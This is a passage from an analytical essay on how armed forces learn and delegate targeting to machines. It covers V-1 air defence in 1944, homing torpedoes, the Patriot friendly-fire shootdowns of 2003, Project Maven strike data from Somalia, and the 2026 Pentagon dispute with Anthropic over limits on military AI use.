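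The reports were frank and showed that raids on rebel camps rarely achieved surprise. One operation near the border looked successful until British officers attached to French forces reported that it had only pushed the violence to the other side. Commanders asked for more translators and intelligence staff, because rebels moved camp before anyone had questioned the prisoners. They also wanted a state of emergency, because without one their soldiers could not fire until somebody fired at them.

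In July 1961 they asked the government to review its policy. The War Office replied that an offensive would require reinforcements, almost certainly delay Britain's withdrawal, and involve it in "a repressive colonial war". The territory's commissioner warned that the British public would not understand losing soldiers for a place about to leave British rule. Ministers chose to wait. Britain handed the territory over to Cameroon that autumn, when 1,000 to 1,200 insurgents were there and controlled part of it.

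Harkness and Hunzeker think emergency powers would probably have worked, since Britain had defeated larger insurgencies in Malaya and Kenya. They add that French and Cameroonian forces had largely ended the violence by 1962. But the operations in Kenya took four years, and the ministers had about two months. The powers would also have included free-fire zones and control of villagers' food, so it was reasonable to expect political damage.

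The intervention lasted only about 14 months, so it is weak evidence about long wars. But it shows that an army can understand a problem, report it and propose a remedy, and still not be allowed to use it. Refusing the remedy may have been the better choice for a government that mainly wanted to leave on time.

### Why heavier losses do not always help

The second premise assumes that losses push a force to learn. How much they do depends on what is keeping it from learning. When feedback is ambiguous, as it was with the Mark 14 torpedo, more combat eventually helps by providing more evidence, though a few careful tests would have provided it sooner. More combat does not correct a bad measure of progress, such as the body count.

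Heavier losses can persuade a leader who fears his officers to accept change, but only once he fears defeat more. They might also make a coup more likely and lead him to tighten his control. In the Southern Cameroons, more British deaths would have strengthened the case for leaving. Losses can also worsen a shortage of resources. Each cargo ship Japan lost left it with less steel and oil for building escorts.

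The premise is therefore too strong. The same obstacles can keep people doing a task even when a force is under heavy pressure to delegate it to machines. The force's measures may not show what it loses by having people do the task, its leaders may fear the political consequences of a change, or its factories may be unable to build the machine.

### The cases that scholars choose

These examples do not show how often armed forces fail to learn, since historians study them because the forces failed. The wider literature is also selective, covering victories and spectacular defeats far more than small wars in which an army merely got by.

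Studying only armies that learned can make an ordinary feature look like a cause of learning. Suppose eight of ten armies famous for learning gave junior officers wide freedom. That freedom would not explain their success if 80 out of 100 forgotten armies that failed to learn had also given it. This is why the Southern Cameroons is a useful case despite its size. Harkness and Hunzeker call it a "most-likely case", one in which the theory ought to succeed if it succeeds anywhere, so a failure there counts for more than another success would.

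Famous failures mislead in a similar way, because the winner may have had the same faults. Japan's navy had an offensive doctrine and too few escorts, and it was slow to start using convoys. The same was true of the US Navy when German submarines attacked shipping off the American east coast in early 1942, but the United States had the shipyards to recover. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011) reduces this problem by comparing opponents, North with South Vietnam and Iraq with Iran, so its evidence includes effective armies as well as poor ones.

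Losers also tend to leave poorer records. The Strategic Bombing Survey gathered about 50 lists and reports on Japanese shipping losses and considered none of the lists complete or accurate. Much of the testimony about the escort command came from men like Oi, who had served in it and had a motive to blame the admirals above them.

Researchers can disagree about whether a force learned. The political scientist Theo Farrell concluded that British units in Helmand, Afghanistan, had shifted towards winning over the population. Harkness and Hunzeker report Catignani's objection that Farrell relied on evidence from fairly senior officers, who had strong incentives to show progress. Catignani studied front-line junior leaders and found that their units still concentrated on fighting the enemy.

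## Machines that took over aiming and sensing in the Second World War

Scholars had no agreed result to count, so they could disagree about whether British units in Helmand had learned. Anti-aircraft gunners can be judged more simply, by whether the aircraft comes down. Much of their work is calculation, most of which they handed to machines during the Second World War.

### Aiming ahead of the target

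A heavy anti-aircraft shell takes several seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gunner has to aim at the point where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. The distance from the aircraft's present position to that point is called the lead. If the aircraft flies straight at a steady speed *v* and the shell takes *t* seconds to arrive, the lead is *v* × *t*.

Germany's V-1 flying bomb was a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead of about 850 kilograms. Hill (1948), the air marshal in charge of the defence, puts its speed over London at about 400 miles an hour, or 180 metres a second, in his despatch *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command*. If a shell took 10 seconds to reach the bomb's path, the gunner had to aim 1,800 metres ahead of the bomb to hit it.

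An error in the estimated speed matters more the longer the shell is in the air. If a gunner estimates the bomb's speed at 171 metres a second, which is 5% too slow, the shell will burst 90 metres behind the bomb after 10 seconds and 180 metres behind it after 20. A one-degree error in the bomb's direction adds a sideways miss of about 31 metres after 10 seconds. If a shell has to burst within 15 metres to do much damage, a gunner firing a shell with a 10-second flight needs to know the speed to within 1.5 metres a second, which is less than 1%.

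The gunner doesn't know the flight time in advance either, because it depends on where the shell will meet the bomb. Ignoring height, suppose a bomb is 4,000 metres away and heading straight for a gun whose shells average 600 metres a second. A shell needs 6.7 seconds to travel 4,000 metres, but by then the bomb will be only 2,800 metres away. A shell needs 4.7 seconds to travel 2,800 metres, but by then the bomb will still be 3,160 metres away. Each repetition gets closer to the correct answer, which is 3,077 metres after 5.1 seconds. A person working this out on paper would not finish before the bomb had passed.

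Finally, the shell had to burst at the right moment. Someone had to set a clockwork fuze before loading the shell. A shell still moving at 400 metres a second travels 40 metres in a tenth of a second, so a small error in the setting could make even a perfectly aimed shell burst too far from its target.

The new gun-control equipment depended on the target flying straight, but a bomber's pilot could turn while the shell was in the air. The V-1 had an autopilot and could not dodge, which is why *制御技術の歴史* (2021), a Japanese article on the work of the historian David Mindell, describes it as an ideal target for this equipment.

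### The battery of 1944

Before the war, machines were already calculating how far ahead of an aircraft gunners should aim. The Sperry company in the United States, for example, built mechanical "directors" full of gears and cams, which the British called predictors. But they needed several people to run them. Some followed the aircraft through telescopes, which were useless in cloud, while others turned handwheels to keep pointers matched inside the director. The gun crews turned more handwheels to aim the guns according to its output.

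By the summer of 1944 the best-equipped batteries did these jobs with a chain of machines. The first in the chain was the SCR-584, an American radar. Once an operator had found a target and locked the radar on to it, the dish followed the target by itself. Its beam pointed slightly off centre and rotated, so the echo from a target away from the centre grew stronger and weaker with each turn. Motors moved the dish until the echo was steady.

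The radar sent the target's position to the M-9 director, an electrical computer from Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Computer History Museum credits the design to David Parkinson, a Bell engineer who conceived it in a dream. The M-9 represented distances as voltages. Its circuits measured how quickly those voltages changed, which gave the target's speed, then multiplied the speed by the shell's flight time and added the resulting lead to the present position. It did the calculation in the example above continuously while the radar was tracking. Servomotors, motors that turn to an ordered position, then pointed the guns.

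The dish and the guns both relied on feedback. Each measured the gap between where it was pointing and where it should point, and used that measurement to drive a motor that closed the gap. George Philbrick, who worked on fire control during the war, wrote in 1945 that "the alignment error serves as datum for its own annihilation". Mindell's (1996) thesis, *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, takes its title from this line.

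The last machine was the proximity fuze, a tiny radio set in the nose of the shell. It transmitted a signal and set off the charge when the reflection from a nearby object became strong enough. General Frederick Pile, who led Britain's Anti-Aircraft Command, described its effect in a despatch published in The London Gazette (1947). An automatic fuze-setter had raised the firing rate of the 3.7-inch gun by about 50% at first and by over 250% later, but someone still had to work out when the shell should explode. With the proximity fuze, the shell still had to pass close to the target, but the crew no longer had to predict exactly when it would do so or set a time.

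| Task | Early in the war | Best batteries of 1944 | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the target | People with telescopes | SCR-584 radar | Picking the target and locking on |
| Calculating the lead | Mechanical director and its operators | M-9 director | Entering corrections, such as wind |
| Pointing the gun | People turning handwheels | Servomotors | Loading and maintenance |
| Bursting the shell | Clockwork fuze, set beforehand | Proximity fuze | Deciding where it was safe to use |
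| Choosing where and when guns may fire | Commanders | Commanders | All of it |

### The guns move to the coast

The first V-1s reached England on 13 June 1944, and the main attack began two days later. About 100 a day came within range of the defences. According to Hill, fighters brought down about 30% of them, and guns and balloons together brought down another 8 to 10%.

The guns did badly partly because the Air Ministry had expected the bombs to fly at 6,000 or 7,000 feet. The bombs flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for the light guns to hit easily. They also crossed the heavy gunners' field of view before the crews could use their instruments and turn their mobile guns by hand. Heavy guns on fixed mountings turned faster because they had electric power, but only 32 were in place by mid-July, according to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the war. The SCR-584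 and the new predictors, which Hill and Pile had been hoping for since February, began to arrive in late June, and crews then had to learn to use them.

The other difficulty was deciding who could fire. The gun belt lay on the North Downs, south of London, with fighters patrolling in front of it. From 19 June, Hill kept the guns silent in very good weather so that fighters could roam freely, and grounded the fighters in bad weather so that the guns could fire. In middling weather both operated, and a fighter could enter the belt if it was chasing a bomb, but the guns then had to stop. Gunners outside the belt had to check that no fighter was near before firing. But the fighters flew at six miles a minute, and gunners watching a bomb often failed to see a fighter coming. Pilots accused gunners of shooting at them, and gunners accused pilots of breaking the rules.

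Human review slowed the guns here, as the third premise expects. Hill removed most of the need for it by keeping his own aircraft away from the guns, rather than by giving the checking to a machine. On 10 July he decided to ban fighters from the gun belt under all circumstances from the 17th. Three days after that decision, one of his staff officers, Air Commodore G. H. Ambler, proposed moving all the guns to the south coast. Crews would have a better view there, and hills would no longer clutter the radar with echoes. They could also use proximity fuzes, which were too dangerous to people and property inland, and most of the bombs they hit would fall into the sea.

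Hill agreed the same day without consulting the Air Staff, who later told him that he should have done so and would be held responsible for the result. The move involved 23,000 men and women, and the heavy guns were in action on the coast by dawn on 17 July. Under the plan, they could fire freely in a strip from 10,000 yards out at sea to 5,000 yards inland. The V-1s reached the coast at 340 miles an hour, a speed at which they crossed the strip in about 90 seconds.

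Hill's totals show what happened next. The percentages below are shares of all the bombs that the defences reported.

| Period | Bombs reported | Brought down by fighters | By guns | By balloons | Reached the target area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 31% | 9% | 2% | 43% |
| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 22% | 32% | 5% | 28% |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 638 | 11% | 52% | 0% | 11% |
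| 3 to 29 March 1945 | 125 | 3% | 70% | 0% | 10% |

The weekly figures rise more steeply. Duncan Sandys, who chaired the government's committee on defence against flying bombs, said that the guns shot down 17% of the bombs that entered their belt in the first week after the move and 74% in the last week (*Flying Bomb Attacks*, Otago Daily Times, 1944). His percentages are not directly comparable with Hill's because they leave out bombs that never reached the guns.

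A third set of figures, in History of War's *General Frederick Alfred Pile, 1884-1976*, puts the guns' share of all the V-1s destroyed at 16% before the move, 24% in the first week after it and nearly 40% in the second week of August. Hill's totals suggest 21% before the move, so the sources disagree about how poor the starting point was, but they all show the guns improving greatly. On 28 August, which Hill singles out, the defences brought down 90 of the 97 bombs that approached, 65 of them with guns, and four reached London.

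### Separating the machines from the move

The new equipment and the new positions came within three weeks of each other, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole change to the machines. The first week on the coast helps to separate the two effects, because the guns had moved but most crews had had little time to practise there. During the first six days, 204 of 473 bombs reached London, or 43%, the same proportion as over the five weeks before the move. The guns did a little better, but the fighters did worse because they had lost part of the area in which they could attack the bombs. The move by itself therefore produced no quick gain, although batteries that had just moved across Kent were unlikely to be at their best.

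The belt stayed on the coast from then until the end of August, so the move cannot directly explain why the guns' weekly success rate rose from 17% to 74% over that period. Better weather cannot explain much of the rise either, because the guns first overtook the fighters during a week of bad weather.

More guns explain some of the improvement. History of War counts 412 heavy guns on the coast on 19 July, and Hill gives 800 for mid-August, about 200 of which were probably in a separate area near the Thames estuary. Even if the number of guns in the belt had doubled, and each gun had kept the same chance of a hit, the belt's success rate would have risen from 17% to only about 31%. Most of the remaining improvement must have come from better equipment, fuzes or more skilful crews.

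The effect of the machines is hard to separate from that of the crews' skill, because an SCR-584 was of little use to a crew that did not know how to run it. The move to the coast also helped with training. On the Downs, gunners had to stand idle whenever fighters were operating, while on the coast they could train whenever they were not firing. Hill also encouraged fighter station commanders to take their grievances to the local battery commanders, and complaints about stray shells soon gave way to stories about pilots who had flown too near the guns.

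There is some evidence from elsewhere of how the machines performed without the move. On the evening of 24 February 1944, four American guns shot down five of 12 German Ju 88 bombers, according to Wikipedia's *M9 gun director*. People remember the best evenings, so this one shows that the equipment could work, but not how well it usually did.

In the autumn, German aircraft launched V-1s over the North Sea at night, and Hill moved guns to the east coast. He could not give the gunners there the same freedom, because British bombers used nearby airfields, and the V-1s often came in at only 1,000 feet. The guns still brought down 321 of the 576 that fighters and warships had not already shot into the sea. So trained crews with the new equipment could do well under tighter rules, although the attack was much lighter than in the summer and they had more time for each bomb.

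These causes depended on one another, so giving each its own percentage would be a mistake. The proximity fuze made the guns far more effective, but they could use it only because Hill had moved them to the coast. Without the fuze and the new radar, that move might have sacrificed much of the fighters' success while the guns kept missing.

### A torpedo that steered towards sound

The Mark 24 torpedo, which American and British aircraft used against submarines from May 1943, could steer itself after release, whereas anti-aircraft guns could not correct a shell's course after firing it. The torpedo's makers called it a mine to keep its purpose secret. It carried four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, spaced around its body. If a submarine's propeller sounded louder on the left, the rudder turned the torpedo left until the sound was equally loud on both sides. If the hydrophones picked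 up nothing, the torpedo circled until they detected a sound.

When an aircrew found a submarine on the surface, they waited for it to dive, because the torpedo made only about 12 knots and a surfaced submarine could outrun it. They then dropped the torpedo close to where the submarine had disappeared. After that nobody could guide it or call it back, so the human task ended earlier than it did with a gun. The torpedo is usually credited with sinking 37 German and Japanese submarines.

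The Mark 24 torpedo fits the claim about war better than the guns do. American scientists started work on it in December 1941, the month the United States entered the war, and had it in use about 17 months later. The US Navy took longer than that to fix its Mark 14 torpedo. The Mark 24 was needed because of the limits of human senses, not because human review was slow. Once a submarine had dived, the people in the aircraft could not see where it went, so someone or something nearer the target had to do the sensing. Human senses had also been the limit in First World War sound ranging.

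The torpedo also shows how a machine that aims can begin to select the target. The crew meant to hit a particular submarine, but the hydrophones responded to propeller noise and could not distinguish a German submarine from a British one. In practice the crew chose the target by choosing when and where to drop the weapon. This was reliable in an empty stretch of the Atlantic but would have been reckless beside a convoy. German submarines began using a homing torpedo in September 1943, and within weeks Allied escorts were towing noisemakers to draw it away, so an attack could fail even when the crew firing the torpedo had judged well.

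### When each stage of delegation came

Most of the ideas behind the guns of 1944 came from peacetime. Mindell's thesis begins in 1916 and follows four groups of American engineers. The Navy and its contractors worked on naval guns, Sperry on feedback devices, Bell Laboratories on amplifiers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on power systems and calculating machines. According to Woodslane's description of *Between Human and Machine*, the 2002 book that grew out of the thesis, these separate engineering cultures converged during the war. Many of the engineers had not been trying to replace gunners. Bell, for example, built its amplifiers to carry telephone calls over long distances.

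War abroad brought the groups together before the United States was fighting. In June 1940, the month France fell, President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), under the engineer Vannevar Bush. Its fire-control section, later Division 7, took over much of the earlier work and paid for directors, radar-controlled devices and psychological models of the people who operated them. Britain was already at war when American scientists began developing the proximity fuze, partly from British work. The US Army was testing an early form of the M-9 when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The United States therefore did much of the building in peacetime, under pressure from a war it could see coming.

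The later stages came in wartime. Factories delivered the M-9 and the SCR-584 in quantity only in 1943 and 1944. The cruiser *Helena* first used proximity fuzes in combat in January 1943, but the Allies kept them away from enemy territory so that the Germans could not copy an unexploded one. British gunners could use them freely against V-1s only once their guns were on the coast. By August 1944, the defence of London depended more on the guns than on the fighters.

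This order of events supports the claim for authorisation and reliance, but less strongly than it seems to. Hill and Pile were asking for the new equipment four months before the first V-1, had to wait for American factories to supply it, and used it as soon as they had trained crews. They had not chosen to keep people in the task when a capable machine was available. Restraint played a part with the fuze, but the reasons were secrecy and safety rather than a wish to keep setting fuzes by hand.

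The V-1 was also a case of wartime delegation, since an autopilot replaced a bomber crew. Hill quotes the last chief of the German air staff as saying that the V-1 and the V-2 rocket were ultimately meant to replace the bomber force. Germany was short of trained crews and aviation fuel, so more bombers would have done little good. Albert Speer, who ran German war production, said the project started in 1942 because the air force envied the army's rocket. In both accounts, German officers adopted the autopilot for reasons other than the slowness of human crews. Of more than 10,000 V-1s aimed at London, 2,419 reached the London region.

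Armed forces kept the machines that had worked in combat, including automatic aiming, even when there was no longer an enemy attacking every night. Britain closed Anti-Aircraft Command in 1955 because jet bombers flew too high and fast for its guns, but those speeds also made it pointless to return to aiming with handwheels. Mindell traces a line from the NDRC's work, through engineers such as Jay Forrester and Claude Shannon, to the command and control systems of the nuclear standoff. Automatic air defence was one result. By contrast, the US Navy distrusted the magnetic exploder for decades after its wartime failures.

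### Whether aiming is a precedent for choosing

The anti-aircraft guns of 1944 are an attractive but limited precedent for handing more of the targeting process to machines. People saw little to lose in the change, and it may have saved thousands of Londoners. But the director, which aimed the guns, only calculated where a given aircraft would be in a few seconds. That calculation had one correct answer, radar could measure the inputs, and a miss showed up almost at once. No person could do the calculation in time, so the machine was more accurate as well as faster, and a commander lost nothing worth having by letting it point the gun.

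Deciding what to shoot at differs from aiming. An echo gives an aircraft's position and speed, but not who is in it or whether destroying it would be worth the harm. A person with more time can often answer those questions better, so speed may make these decisions worse in a way it did not make aiming worse. The results can also be harder to check, since a gun crew could see a V-1 fall, but a staff may never learn whether it bombed the right house.

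The V-1 made it unusually easy to decide what to shoot at. Hill's radar operators could recognise it by the way it flew, and observers by its noise and the flame behind it. It had no crew, and no friendly aircraft looked or sounded like it. The main danger in firing was to British pilots and people on the ground, which is why Hill worried so much about where the guns stood. A defence that faced crewed aircraft among airliners could have used the same machines for aiming and still needed far longer to decide whether to fire.

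Yet aiming and choosing targets were never completely separate. On the Downs, gunners had to decide about each aircraft individually. On the coast, Hill had made much of that decision in advance by clearing a strip of sky, which allowed the faster machines to be useful. In Hepworth and colleagues' terms, this was a human decision to move from control to command. Hill also restricted the guns' permission to fire when conditions changed. In autumn 1944 the east coast guns could aim as well as before, but he held their fire when British bombers were due overhead, because a proximity fuze would burst beside a bomber as readily as beside a flying bomb.

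## Authority given to machines in peacetime

Hill could hold his guns' fire for a British bomber because a V-1 took several minutes to fly from the coast to London, and fighters had another chance to shoot it down on the way. Ballistic and anti-ship missiles leave much less time. During the Cold War, the United States fielded defences that could fire at such missiles without a person approving each shot, before any such missile had sunk an American ship. These defences are the best evidence that the pressure to delegate can arise in peacetime.

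### Seconds to decide

Course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and that of its longer-range Al Hussein at six to seven. A defending battery can't use most of that time, because the missile is beyond radar range for much of the flight and the interceptor needs time to reach it.

Suppose a radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away, approaching at 1.2 kilometres a second. The crew wants to destroy it at least 20 kilometres away, in case it carries a chemical warhead. The missile will cover the 40 kilometres to that point in about 33 seconds. An interceptor that averages 1 kilometre a second needs 20 seconds to get there, so it must leave within 13 seconds of detection. If the radar takes 5 seconds to establish the missile's path, the crew has about 8 seconds to decide. If the missile flew at 2 kilometres a second, the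 crew would have no time to decide.

These numbers are invented, but the result is realistic. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time for one real decision in 2003 at less than 10 seconds. A commander can gain time only by setting rules in advance for what the machine may fire at.

### Automatic modes in the Cold War

In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with missiles. The US Navy had suffered no such loss, but it developed Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, and began fitting it to ships in 1980. Phalanx can search for a missile, track it and fire without further orders. It works only over the last kilometre or two. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1,500 metres in five seconds, so the crew mainly decides whether to switch on the automatic mode.

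The Navy developed its Aegis system, which entered service in 1983, out of a different fear, that Soviet forces would fire dozens of missiles at an aircraft carrier at once. Officers enter rules about a target's speed, height and direction. In the most automatic setting, the system fires at anything that fits the rules unless someone stops it.

Navies at peace did not always use the authority they had built into these machines. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had Phalanx, but the crew had left it on standby. A captain operating among airliners and neutral aircraft had good reason to be wary of an automatic gun. But human control did not always prevent mistakes either. A year later the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and decided to shoot it down,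 killing 290 people.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must approve each launch, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake, but Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace.

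By Hawley's account, the Army included an automatic mode in Patriot because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode. They first used it in combat in 1991, against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's history up to 1991 supports the claim that war brings pressure to delegate, because the Army had the mode for seven years and allowed its use when an enemy fired missiles too fast for people to handle.

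The Army then came to rely more on Patriot in peacetime. The system seemed to have done well in 1991, although outside scientists disputed that, and the Army kept using the automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army admitted in a briefing that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had let other skills "atrophy". Operational tests also showed that the software sometimes confused one kind of target with another, but the Army did little about it. A force at peace suffers as little from trusting a new machine too much as it does from keeping outdated methods.

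### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. Britain's Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

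The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, probably without its crew knowing. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The inquiry also criticised the "wide classification criteria" in Patriot's software, according to The Independent's *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado*. With loose criteria, the software can mistake an aircraft descending towards a base near the radar for an incoming missile.

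After this loss, commanders kept Patriot's launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. That precaution failed on 2 April, when radar interference created a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, on 25 March, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had targeted it, but nobody died.

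The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, named three shortfalls. The system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries shared too little information with other radars and aircraft. Patriot also operated in a "largely automatic" way, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The board thought automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq's attacks were light. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in about 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

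With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even very accurate software can mistake some for missiles. Suppose the batteries observed friendly aircraft two million times and the software made this mistake in one of every million observations. The Army should then expect two false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. Two of the 11 actual American Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft.

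The MIT slides suggest that crews still used the automatic mode because failing to fire might lead to thousands of deaths, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds about 1%. But the deadliest Iraqi missile strike of 1991 killed 28 American soldiers. If a missile would kill 28 people and a mistaken shot would kill a crew of two, the threshold rises to about 7%. The case for firing at doubtful tracks therefore depends on how destructive the expected attack is. Automatic firing also had benefits, since the board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

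### Whether war tightened human control

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, stopped its crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Combat led commanders to take authority back from a machine within two weeks, which partly answers the question about reversal.

| Period | Rule or practice | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | Guidance against using the automatic mode | Peace |
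| 1991 | Automatic mode used against ballistic missiles | Gulf War |
| 1991–2003 | Automatic mode kept, with less experienced crews | No major war |
| 23 March to 2 April 2003 | Launchers on standby | Iraq War |
| After 2 April 2003 | No launch without Air Force permission | Iraq War and after |

Patriot gained authority in 1991, when war showed that people were too slow, but was restricted in 2003 after it proved unreliable in combat. Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

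The tighter rule was never seriously tested, though. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask the Air Force's permission to fire, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of use. It did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the Patriot batteries. If Iraq had been firing ten a day, commanders might have returned authority to the batteries and accepted some risk to aircraft.

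Changing the rules was also easier than improving the crews. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which required new software, displays and training. The Army added a larger command post to oversee firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Yet in a 2006 operational test, crews again made mistakes like those of 2003 far too often. By 2017, according to Hawley, training was still not much longer. He had warned about the problem for a decade before the shootdowns, so he was not a neutral judge, but the board reached similar conclusions.

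### Project Maven, from drone video to targeting

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video, because there was more footage than people could watch. If 20 drones each film for 24 hours, watching everything once takes 60 eight-hour shifts, and an analyst may miss a truck that appears for three seconds. Maven's software used computer vision to look for vehicles and people in the images.

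Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who set up Maven, also wanted to preserve the American military's technological lead over China and Russia. Much of the urgency behind Maven therefore came from fear of a large war, although its video came from small wars the United States was already fighting. No enemy was inflicting heavy losses because American analysts were slow.

Maven then grew well beyond video. Newsmax describes it as an overlay that combines satellite images, intelligence and troop positions, and offers commanders ways to strike a target. Google, the first main contractor, withdrew after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data company with many government clients, replaced it. The Pentagon used Maven on a large scale in the Iran war of 2026.

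An early case from Syria shows how software that detects targets can affect a human decision to kill. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The commander gave the order, but he might not have known about the vehicle without the software.

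### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Namir Shabibi's article, which The Intercept published in November 2026 together with Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm from military action, also examines Somalia. The journalist Katrina Manson had reported that American forces there began using Maven in December 2017. Shabibi compared the alleged American strikes that Airwars recorded in Somalia in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the article.

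| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

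The comparison cannot show what Maven contributed, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and other changes came at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that had required near certainty before a strike. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the administration let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. The looser rules were already in force for about nine of the 24 months in the "before" period, which further complicates the comparison.

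Politics is more likely than Maven to be the main cause of the increase in strikes. Strikes fell steeply under President Biden even though Maven still existed, and Oladipo reports 144 strikes in the first year of Trump's second term. Both could have contributed, because looser rules let commanders strike more targets and Maven was designed to find more targets for them.

Shabibi makes a stronger case that no evidence supports advocates' claims that Maven reduced civilian harm or made strikes more accurate. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company's technology was critical to deterring war and protecting civilians, but the reply, as reported, included no data on Somalia. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

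Manson's book reports that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the models on video from there. She also writes that in Somalia "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". If so, American forces tried the software there partly because mistakes would do little harm to their operations. That motive is almost the opposite of pressure to delegate, and it may be common when forces have new machines but no dangerous enemy.

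### American policy before the Iran war

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons and renamed the process the Warfighting Acquisition System. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Both changes are evidence of peacetime pressure, because they came before the Iran war, when American forces were not suffering heavy losses from slow purchasing or slow decisions. They also suggest that officials think peace makes an organisation too cautious and that talking about war can overcome this caution. Wartime language may also help a minister overrule officials who object for good reasons.

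The January strategy also called for contracts that let the Pentagon use AI for any lawful purpose. This conflicted with the terms set by Anthropic, whose language model, Claude, let people question Maven in ordinary English. Anthropic was willing to supply its models for other military work, but not for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to attack targets without a person. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for the uses Anthropic opposed, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

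Each side had a reasonable point. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so a promise to stay within the law would still have allowed much of what worried Anthropic. But a company's terms of use are a poor substitute for public rules, because voters cannot remove its executives and a commander may not know exactly what the terms forbid. The dispute was mainly about who should set the limits, and it is not evidence that the Pentagon was about to automate strikes.

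The dispute reached a crisis in late February 2026, just before the first strikes on Iran. Preparations for war may have made the Pentagon less willing to compromise, although its demand for unrestricted lawful use was already in the January strategy. According to Newsmax, the Pentagon said that Google, xAI and OpenAI were candidates to replace Claude. Google had already dropped its own restrictions on military work. A supplier that sets limits can slow delegation only until the Pentagon finds another.

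Machines can also gain authority because nobody has written down what people must still do. Lugo and Davis studied the Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway, the standard process for buying software, in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). They followed two invented programmes, one that uses AI and one that does not, through the documents and decisions required in the planning phase. At each step they judged whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support.

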